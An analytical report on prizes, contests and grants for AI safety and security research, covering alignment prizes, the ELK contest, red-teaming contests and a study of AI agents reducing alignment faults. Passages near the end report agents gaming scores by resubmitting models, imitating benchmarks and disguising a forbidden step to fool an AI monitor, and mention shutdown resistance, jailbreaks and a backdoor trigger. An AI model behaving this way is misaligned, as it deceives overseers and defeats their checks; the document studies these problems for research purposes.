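An Anthropic fellow earns $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. That is roughly the average salary for an AI safety researcher in the United States, and more than six times what an average member of a 15-person team could expect to win from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The fellow is also paid even if the research fails. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so the programme can't reach most of the olympiad contestants from poor countries whom Agarwal and Gaule want to help.

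The fellowship has also widened beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks for January 2027 in AI safety, AI security, the performance of machine-learning systems, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Laboratories use reinforcement learning to make models more capable as well as safer. A single hiring figure for all the fellows will no longer show how many went into safety.

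### When AI can win the contest

Contests are becoming less useful as signals because AI can now do much of the work. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, an OpenAI system beat all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). At that year's university programming world finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10 (Willison, 2025).

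Those systems competed openly as AI, but employers have a problem when human entrants can use AI secretly. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of data from picoCTF, a large student security contest run by Carnegie Mellon. The 2026 contest had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams, and the top 50 teams tied by solving every challenge. The table shows the change.

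| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams ranked 6 to 50 that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71 percent | 5,150 | 0 percent |
| 2022 | 92 percent | 1,000 | 0 percent |
| 2023 | 79 percent | 1,800 | 4 percent |
| 2024 | 88 percent | 1,500 | 6 percent |
| 2025 | 81 percent | 1,500 | 0 percent |
| 2026 | 100 percent | 0 | 18 percent |

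The median time for the first team to solve a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026. Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools people used, so the data don't prove that AI was responsible. But nearly half of active first-time entrants solved a hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20 to 26 percent in most earlier years, and it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden jump.

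AI has made it easier for a weak candidate to get a good result, which lowers c₂ in the signalling condition. Suppose that one applicant in ten is able, and that half of the able applicants and 2 percent of the others reach the top score. An employer who hires a top scorer then gets an able person 74 percent of the time. If AI raises those rates to 90 percent and 40 percent, that falls to 20 percent.

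*The CTF scene is dead* describes the same problem from a player's side. Teams can now start an AI agent on each challenge and work only on those still unsolved an hour later. The author argues that open contests now test who can afford to run the most agents, and that their results are a weaker guide for recruiters than they used to be. Some of the strongest teams have stopped playing or play with far fewer people, and Plaid CTF, one of the best-regarded contests, is no longer running.

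AI is changing professional security work more slowly than it is changing security contests. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by Include Security, a consultancy that took part in a San Francisco contest, argues that language models are especially well suited to contest challenges, while professional assessments still need experienced people to guide the models. If that is right, employers still need the people these contests used to identify.

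Some organisers have banned AI and made people compete in person. EPFL (2026), a Swiss technical university, brought ten teams to its campus for the LakeCTF final and allowed no language models. Supervision also seems to work in mathematics. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), a high-school student's account, reports that results in supervised contests have hardly changed. But on Canada's take-home test, one possible route to its olympiad team, students needed a perfect score to advance for the first time, and the organisers discontinued the test over concerns about cheating.

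Supervision makes a contest less open. A student with a laptop and no money can enter an online contest from anywhere, but a supervised final in Switzerland has only ten teams. Organizers also usually choose finalists through online qualifiers. *The CTF scene is dead* points out that if AI agents win the qualifiers, fewer able people will reach the final. Its author thinks bans on AI in online contests are almost impossible to enforce, and that challenges designed to defeat AI tend to be unpleasant for humans too.

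Other organisers have made AI part of the contest. UC Santa Barbara's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) describes new challenges built around AI agents, which students faced in March alongside traditional ones. The AI Cyber Challenge went furthest, because its entries were themselves AI systems. Microsoft still learned something from the result about the people who had built the winner, but employers will learn less from such results as AI does more of the building.

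## What have prizes for AI safety research produced?

Prizes for AI safety research have produced some useful papers and brought a few people into the field, but nobody has won one by solving a major problem. Five of the best-known prizes, which ran between 2017 and 2025, paid out less than $1 million in total. Organisers usually published how many entries they received but rarely how many entrants were new to the field, so most of the evidence about newcomers comes from what entrants wrote in comment threads and from a few careers that are easy to look up.

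### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new work on AI alignment. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, funded the prize. Anyone could enter by publishing their work online within two months, and the organisers chose the winners by their own judgement.

The AI alignment prize received over 40 entries, and its organisers tripled the prize money (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The $5,000 first prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, for a list of the ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can miss the goal. For example, a school paid for its exam results may stop teaching anything that isn't examined. Garrabrant had left the piece a fifth written for months and said it probably would have stayed unfinished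 without the prize. Finishing it also led Garrabrant to write more in public, and another researcher soon helped turn it into a formal paper.

So the prize produced extra work, but from someone whose job was already alignment. Four of the six winners worked at MIRI or at the Foundational Research Institute, another non-profit. The other two had no affiliation.

One amateur commented that the prize had spurred them to put some effort into alignment. They were confident the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that the prize had signaled that serious researchers wanted to hear from people like them.

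The second round's first prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. In the comments under Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, a reader asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should reward a paper that was already under way. A commenter who seems to be Christiano, since they treat the unspent prize money as their own, replied that people who do good alignment work should be well paid whatever prompted them. If only work prompted by the prize could win, they added, every winner would need to make it look as if the prize had prompted theirs.

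A prize for work that people would have done anyway is close to a recognition prize, and it gives newcomers little reason to start working on AI safety.

Entries soon collapsed. The table uses the counts from Sempere, in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, and adds the average prize money per entry.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
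| Early 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Mid-2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Late 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average prize money per entry was five times as high in the last round as in the first, but the number of entrants had fallen by three quarters. Under the raffle model, better odds and a larger prize pool should have attracted more people.

Commenters on Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, offered several explanations. Slepnev thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. One reader had not entered because a winning entry looked like a month's work. American AI safety researchers now earn an average of about $16,000 a month, more than twice the largest prize the contest ever paid. Other readers had lost interest because the winners seemed to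 be established people who would have done the work anyway.

Alex Turner, who shared first place in the last round, suspected that about 30 early entrants had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. Turner had felt the same in the second round.

Turner is also the best example of a newcomer in this contest. Turner won an award in the third round for a way to stop an AI from causing side effects. At the time, Turner was a student researching the design of molecules and thought about alignment for perhaps five to ten hours a week, on walks and in dull classes. Turner then won again with a paper on penalising an AI for changes to what it could achieve later. But Turner had developed the first idea for an application to CHAI, a research centre for AI safety, and CHAI (2019) describes Turner as a former intern. The internship probably did more than the prize to bring Turner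 into alignment.

Slepnev proposed ending the contest, partly because judging took time and partly because running a project that had stopped growing wasn't fun. One reader objected that a year was too short a trial. People will plan six months of work around a prize only if they expect it to still exist at the end, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev had announced each round separately. The objection seems right, since we can't tell from three rounds of decline what a guaranteed five-year prize would have done.

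Slepnev came to think that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to get more people involved. Slepnev wrote that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. Fellowships such as MATS later offered something very similar. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the contest, but a reader who looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

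### The diamond in the vault

In early 2022 Christiano's new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered far more money for a much narrower task, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault with controls too complicated for people to follow. The owners watch through a camera, but a robber or the AI itself could tamper with it, so they want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They can train it to answer correctly in simple cases that they can check. But an AI that reports what a human viewer would believe does just as well in those cases as one that reports the truth, and their answers differ only in cases that nobody can check.

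ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the contest as a kind of game in which an entrant proposed a way of training the AI and ARC looked for any imaginable situation where it would fail. A proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published won at least $5,000, even if ARC then thought of a new one that defeated it. A very promising idea that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000.

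This was a clever design for a problem nobody knew how to solve, because an entrant could win by getting one step further. ARC also publicly answered even basic questions, and told people who sent a rough outline whether it was likely to qualify. By contrast, entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had to finish their work before they knew whether the judges wanted anything like it.

ARC said that a major purpose of its ELK contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and admitted to being "a bit desperate" to improve its hiring. ARC then had two researchers and worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they thought they needed more experience. Karnofsky thought a general technical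 background probably mattered a lot, but a background in alignment didn't.

In the first batch, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC eventually received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, but more than a quarter of the proposals earned something, which is unusually generous for a contest and close to the gradual rewards that Slepnev had wanted.

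No proposal solved ELK. ARC later published a paper on a different question, how to reason formally when you assume by default that things are independent, which it described as central to its own approach to ELK. The contest therefore doesn't seem to have given ARC the idea it pursued next.

ARC's contest did better as a way of finding people. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, had a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Hilton later joined ARC as a researcher and has served as its executive director. If Hilton was the only hire, ARC spent $274,000 to find one researcher, slightly less than the lowest salary OpenAI has advertised for an alignment researcher. That is a reasonable price for a future director, though Hilton already knew the field and might have joined without a contest.

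Sam Marks won a prize in ARC's 2022 ELK contest while finishing a Harvard doctorate in a very abstract branch of pure mathematics. Marks joined the MATS fellowship that summer, then took a postdoctoral job studying the inner workings of language models. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, Marks now leads a safety team at Anthropic that works on honesty and on auditing models for bad goals. That work is close to the problem ARC set in the contest.

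Marks is the best example from any of these prizes of a newcomer who stayed in the field. His case doesn't show whether the contest caused his move into alignment, because a mathematician who spends part of the winter on ELK is probably already curious about the subject. It is also weak evidence about the other people who sent proposals, most of whom are much harder to trace.

### Tasks that bigger models got wrong

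Language models usually improve as they get bigger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which bigger models do worse. The organisers hoped these tasks would reveal cases where ordinary training teaches a model something harmful, before models are powerful enough for it to matter.

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in smaller prizes. Entrants supplied a set of test questions, which the organisers ran on several families of models, including some withheld from the contest. They also paid people to answer the questions, and many of the winning tasks were easy for humans. A panel decided whether a task was important, but much of the judging was based on measurements.

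The first round drew 43 submissions and produced four third prizes, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*. Over both rounds, the organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any second prizes, so most of the $250,000 was never spent.

The 11 tasks became the core of a research paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), whose author list seems to include prizewinners as well as organisers. Authorship may well be worth more to a student than a small cash prize, and it costs the sponsor almost nothing.

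Some findings didn't hold for later or larger models. In a winning task called hindsight neglect, a model had to judge whether somebody had made a sensible bet, and bigger models increasingly judged by whether the bet had paid off. Comments under *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* quote OpenAI's report that GPT-4, released in 2023, reversed the trend. On some other tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again with the largest ones.

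The result was disappointing for anyone who had hoped to find permanent flaws in how models learn, and hindsight neglect was more of a reasoning mistake than a dangerous goal. But researchers did learn from the reversal that a trend across today's models can be a poor guide to the next one. They could learn this only because the contest had left behind tasks that anyone could run on a new model, whereas an essay on the same subject would have been much harder to prove wrong.

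The organisers don't appear to have published how many entrants were new to safety research. The contest suited people who already knew how to test language models, so it probably attracted many from neighbouring areas of AI who could switch with little effort.

### Wrong goals, off switches and worldviews

The AI Alignment Awards went back to open-ended problems. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 across two contests, open to anyone.

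One contest was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program trained on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run to the right, and will then run skilfully past the coin if somebody moves it. The other contest was about the shutdown problem. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve much once it is off, but an AI that is rewarded for being switched off may try to make that happen. Entrants had to find a design that avoids both problems.

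*Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* reports that judges read 118 submissions and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. None of the winning entries solved either problem. The shutdown contest paid for results, but it was itself supported by an upfront grant of $75,000, which Open Philanthropy had recommended.

The number of entries is respectable for a hard task with subjective judging. But this format may deter established scientists. A computer science professor who sees a large prize, vague criteria and judges from a small research community may well suspect that insiders will win. Tests on hidden models, like those in the Inverse Scaling Prize, partly remove that suspicion.

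In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its beliefs about the risks from AI, and received 135 submissions. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden and dangerous jump in AI abilities. The foundation deserves credit for paying people to disagree with it. But the entrants were arguing about how much safety research the world needs, and an essay that persuaded the foundation the risk was small would have steered money away from the field.

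The foundation also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, outside the contest rules, for a tournament on existential risks. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, so the award must have had almost no additional effect.

### SafeBench

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models, and a popular one can influence what a whole field works on. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran a competition called SafeBench for new benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the $250,000 in prizes. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced the winners in 2025. Three winners received $50,000 each, which left $100,000 for five others, or $20,000 each if they shared it equally.

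AgentDojo, one of the three, tests whether an AI agent can do its job while under attack. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, the company built the benchmark with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, before it won. Invariant Labs also writes that the benchmark has sparked a lot of interest, but the company is describing its own work.

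AgentDojo would very likely exist without SafeBench. A company and a university already had good reasons to build it, and the conference had already recognized it. Its developers were AI security researchers before the prize, and $50,000 shared among a research team wouldn't pay for many months of further work.

SafeBench may have persuaded some machine learning researchers who didn't win to build a safety benchmark instead of another kind. That would be a cheap way to steer them, since they could publish the result in the usual places even without a prize. According to the think tank Rethink Priorities, the organisers of earlier Center for AI Safety contests found that participation depended heavily on whether a topic belonged to mainstream research. Nobody seems to have measured how many SafeBench entrants changed topic.

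### Paying the public to test models

The largest recent contests ask people to test finished AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one on 22 models whose names they hid from the contestants. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, and Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success (Gray Swan, 2025).

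Many of these successes probably repeated the same few ideas, so they aren't comparable to the $10,000 flaws that DARPA paid for. But the contest gave a government institute far more test data than its own staff could have produced in a month. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also worked with Gray Swan on a large contest of this kind, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls the format a unique way to see how well systems withstand attacks.

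Contestants need only a computer and some spare evenings, so these contests are good at reaching people outside the field. For the same reason, entering is weak evidence of commitment. Gray Swan's headline figures also count attempts rather than people.

OpenAI ran a public contest in 2025 that asked entrants for written reports on their findings, among other things. Durner, who took part, wrote that it drew more than 600 submissions despite the slim odds of winning. Fifteen teams from among the winners and honourable mentions later gave talks on their results. Durner had also updated their own entry slightly since the contest closed. This is a modest sign that the most successful entrants kept engaging with the work after the contest.

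The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a smaller contest. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* describes how they hid a trigger in a model that anyone could download and offered $50,000 to people who could work out what it was. The contest is a good test of methods for looking inside models because the organisers know the answer. Jane Street also hires many people who are good at hard puzzles, so some of the talent that such a contest uncovers may end up in finance.

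### What an hour of research costs

In 2022 a junior researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours studying whether a much bigger prize would do better, to help the think tank decide whether to set up an organisation to run one. The resulting estimate is very rough, as the researcher repeatedly says, but it is one of the few attempts to put a price on the research time that a safety prize attracts.

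The researcher started from the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems in mathematics. Someone else had guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems. The researcher multiplied that by seven to get seven million hours over about 20 years, or 350,000 a year. In the middle scenario, an alignment prize would attract half a year's worth of that attention, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted as much work would cost about $570 an hour. In an optimistic scenario, which the researcher gave a 5 percent chance, the prize would attract ten times as many hours and the cost would fall to between $57 and $570 an hour.

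AI safety researchers in the United States earn an average of about $98 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. In the middle scenario, even the $100 million prize costs nearly six times as much per hour as hiring people. The researcher noticed this problem and listed very large salaries as an option that might work better.

The estimate probably still overstates what prizes achieve, because it credits the Millennium Prizes with all the hours that mathematicians spent on those problems, and many of them would have done the work without a prize. A colleague at Rethink Priorities argued that an alignment prize would achieve much only if most of the contestants were new to the field, and that the people who care most about the money may not be the best researchers. However, the sponsor would pay the full sum only if somebody solved a problem that was worth that much.

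The researcher later wished they had started their calculation from the existing alignment prizes. ARC paid about $1,400 for each ELK proposal, and the AI Alignment Prize paid about $600 for each entry. If the average entry took 20 hours, which is a guess, that is about $70 an hour for ELK and $30 for the AI Alignment Prize. These figures leave out the judges' time, and many of the hours came from people who already worked on alignment. Still, they suggest that small prizes buy attention at a reasonable price. Entrants bear most of the burden, which may be why so few of them came back to the AI Alignment Prize.

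### Grants for the same work

Governments and companies now put far more into alignment grants than these prizes paid. The biggest recent programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with partners. UK AISI gives the total funding as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for a full proposal and funded 60.

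If the full £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, roughly twice what ARC paid all the ELK winners together. The actual average may be lower, because the institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026 that may draw on the same money. Recipients can also get computing and collaborators, which a cash prize doesn't provide.

The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That range is promising for bringing outsiders into alignment, and so is the number of institutions, since far fewer than 466 can have an established alignment group. But an economist who wins a grant may have been writing about AI for years, and some of the money went to organisations that already specialise in safety, such as LawZero, a non-profit that tries to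 design safer kinds of AI.

The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research or whether recipients will stay in the field. In a few years, somebody could compare the 60 recipients with the 41 applicants whom the institute shortlisted but rejected. If the rejected applicants moved towards the topic as much as the recipients did, as happened with the Swedish foundation, the process of writing the 800 applications may have steered more people than the grants did.

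OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants sought newcomers more openly. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time. The programme offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A commenter under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's side. University laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, with an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

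Graduate students could apply for $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The $75,000 stipend is far below a salary at an AI company but compares well with what a student could expect to win in a contest.

OpenAI says it required recipients only to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. These terms suit researchers who hate paperwork, but OpenAI wouldn't learn from them whether a physicist who tried alignment for a year went back to physics afterwards.

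AI companies have also pooled money with philanthropists. The AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million, began in late 2023 with backers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

These kinds of support are hard to separate, as an earlier set of grants shows. Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment research on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and most of the named recipients were university researchers. One was David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Marks, the ELK winner, did postdoctoral work in Bau's group. The contest may have given Marks a reason to try alignment, but the fellowship and the university job made it possible to work on it full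 time.

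## Which AI safety and security problems suit a prize, and which need a grant?

Prizes suit problems where a sponsor can define success in advance and check for it easily. Software repair mostly fits, although many bad repairs pass automatic tests. Training a known fault out of a model fits even better, but AI agents are already good at it, so a prize may attract people who aren't needed. New alignment ideas fit badly because experienced researchers barely agree on which ones are good, so a grant is usually a better way to fund them.

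### What a prize needs

Entrants spend their own time and money based on the prize announcement, so the sponsor has to state the goal clearly before anyone starts. "Stop this input from crashing the program and break nothing else" would work as a goal, but "Make AI systems honest" wouldn't, because two teams could build very different systems and both reasonably believe they had won.

A prize's goal also has to stay hard until the deadline, which is difficult to ensure in AI. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts and its fastest run cost about $50. A sponsor who had promised $1 million to the first team whose AI broke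 into that network would have overpaid badly. With a grant, the funder and the researchers can agree on a harder target halfway through.

A prize needs a test that is cheap and reliable, because the sponsor must judge every entry. The test also has to keep working once people build entries to pass it. A fixed list of questions may measure deception well until somebody trains a model on the list, and prize money gives people a reason to do that.

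A prize should also produce results that help defenders more than attackers. Sponsors often make winners publish their work, and a contest for the best way to get weapons advice out of a chatbot would produce a list of working methods. A contract is safer for this research because the funder can choose who does it and keep the results private.

### Repairs that pass every automatic test

Software repair has a clear goal and an obvious test. The organisers rebuild the program, feed it the input that used to crash it, and run the project's own checks to see whether everything else still works.

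Automatic checks can miss bad repairs, including many by the two simple AI agents that repaired about half the planted flaws from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang and colleagues report that human reviewers examined the repairs that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the agent specialising in security and 20 of 53 (38 percent) from Claude Code, the general-purpose agent. A contest that relied on the automatic checks would have ranked the specialised agent first, although Claude Code correctly repaired slightly more flaws, 33 to 31.

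Some of the bad repairs only hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges. Another introduced a memory leak.

Both agents ran on a model from early 2025. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but checking their repairs may still be expensive. The two agents used about $341 of model time, while reviewing their repairs took two person-weeks. At $150 an hour, that review would cost $12,000, or about 35 times as much as producing the repairs.

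In the final, DARPA strengthened the automatic test by running each team's repairs against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found. A team that fixed only the case it knew about could therefore fail on a rival's input. This check costs almost nothing and works better with more entrants, but it can't catch a repair that gets the colours wrong, because that error doesn't cause a crash.

The organisers also wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old flaws without copying them, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. But a few were back doors given away by the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag contest, and an agent could repair them by deleting the marked code.

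To discourage guessing, DARPA reduced a team's score on each program according to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a reduction of 6 percent for a team that was right half the time and 13 percent for one that was right 40 percent of the time, with almost no reduction at 90 percent. Those figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. By this formula, even a team that was wrong three times out of four would keep 68 percent of its points. DARPA wanted teams to experiment, so it had a reason to be lenient. But a volunteer who maintains a program for free would soon stop reading repairs from somebody who was wrong half the time. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs in the final were correct, compared with 32 percent of Theori's and 23 percent of Fuzzing Brain's, whose errors came mostly in bursts on one or two programs. A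 sponsor who wants maintainers to use the results should probably penalise errors more heavily, or hold back part of the prize until a maintainer accepts the repair.

A prize for repairing software flaws carries a fairly low risk of helping attackers. A repair protects everyone who installs it, whereas an input that crashes a program shows attackers where to strike. Most of the flaws in the final were artificial, so finding them gave attackers nothing to use. The contractor Kudu Dynamics arranged disclosure of the real ones with two open-source security groups. Attackers can also use the published systems to search for flaws, but that probably matters less now that a commercial model can break into a simulated company for $50.

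Zhang and colleagues also suggest that organisers build basic systems of their own and run them alongside the entries. A sponsor could then see during the contest how much better the teams were doing than anyone could with standard tools.

### Faults that AI agents can already reduce

Researchers have built benchmarks for several kinds of deception in language models, although deception sounds much harder to score than a crash. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used such benchmarks to test whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. It covered ten faults, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

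Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result and added it to a leaderboard that all five could see. The agents continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

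closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 40 percent honest answers to 70 percent has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results (the kth root of the product of k results). If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 40 percent but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one benchmark, the improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

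The researchers took other precautions that a prize organiser could copy. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden. They disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, because making a model useless can also make it very safe. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw the result, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code.

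The agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. Only the resubmissions worked, and only one of those reached the top three for its fault.

A prize would also tempt people to submit repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score. If random error typically moves each score up or down by about two points, someone who submits the same model 150 times can expect a best score about five points too high. Limiting submissions and retesting the finalists on fresh questions would both help.

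With these safeguards, reducing a well-measured fault meets the conditions for a prize about as well as any safety problem does. But it carries some risk of misuse. One of the agents' methods against jailbreaks changed the part of a model's internal activity that controls refusals, and changing it in the opposite direction is a known way to make a model stop refusing.

But the problem may not need more people. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose their own methods. The researchers had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the faults, every human idea either achieved nothing or failed the check on the model's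 other abilities.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model time, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips used for training.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted each idea once and never learned how it did. The agents' best result was also the best of roughly 150, so it was partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

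They also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no detectable difference, and this result is harder to explain away.

The agents also did well on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours reducing all ten faults at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

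The easiest problems to score may be the ones that least need more people. If a foundation offered $1 million for the biggest reduction in a deception score, the sensible way to enter would be to run many AI agents. The foundation would get a better score, but it could have bought the agents' time for much less. The winners would also learn more about managing agents than about deception, and people already make a similar complaint about capture-the-flag contests.

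People still have to decide what to measure. The agents had nothing to work towards until somebody had built and checked the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. A sponsor could offer a prize for turning a few examples of a new fault into a test. The organisers could check whether the test reliably brings out the fault and whether models can detect that they are being tested. SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize both paid for tests, though neither set those requirements.

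Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Testing for them is slow and expensive, so few outsiders could afford to enter a contest. A grant seems better for this work because it pays for the computing in advance.

### When experts can't agree on a good idea

A prize for the best new alignment idea depends on judges, and there is now some evidence about how well they agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can recognise good safety research, but first they needed to know how consistently people recognise it. They asked ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals, which Claude had written from real examples. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

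Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50 percent. Suppose that one proposal really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The table uses this to estimate how often a single judge would be right.

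| Judgments compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one judge |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments, before discussion | 53 percent | 62 percent |
| Strongly confident judgments, after discussion | 68 percent | 80 percent |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77 percent | 87 percent |

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A contest judge can't be so selective, because the best entries may be close together and somebody has to win. After the discussions, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was about 49 percent, so discussion alone didn't help.

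Suppose two people compete for a $50,000 prize and a single judge picks the better entry 62 percent of the time. Having the better entry raises a competitor's chance of winning from 38 to 62 percent, which adds about $12,000 to their expected winnings. With a perfect judge, it would add the full $50,000. A larger panel is more accurate, but it would take about 11 such judges, voting independently, for the majority to be right 80 percent of the time.

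The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal before the discussions, and a serious prize committee would take longer. That would remove some of the disagreement, since in 17 percent of cases one of the researchers had misread the proposal. But more reading time wouldn't settle most of the disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings (23 percent), or from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality (21 percent).

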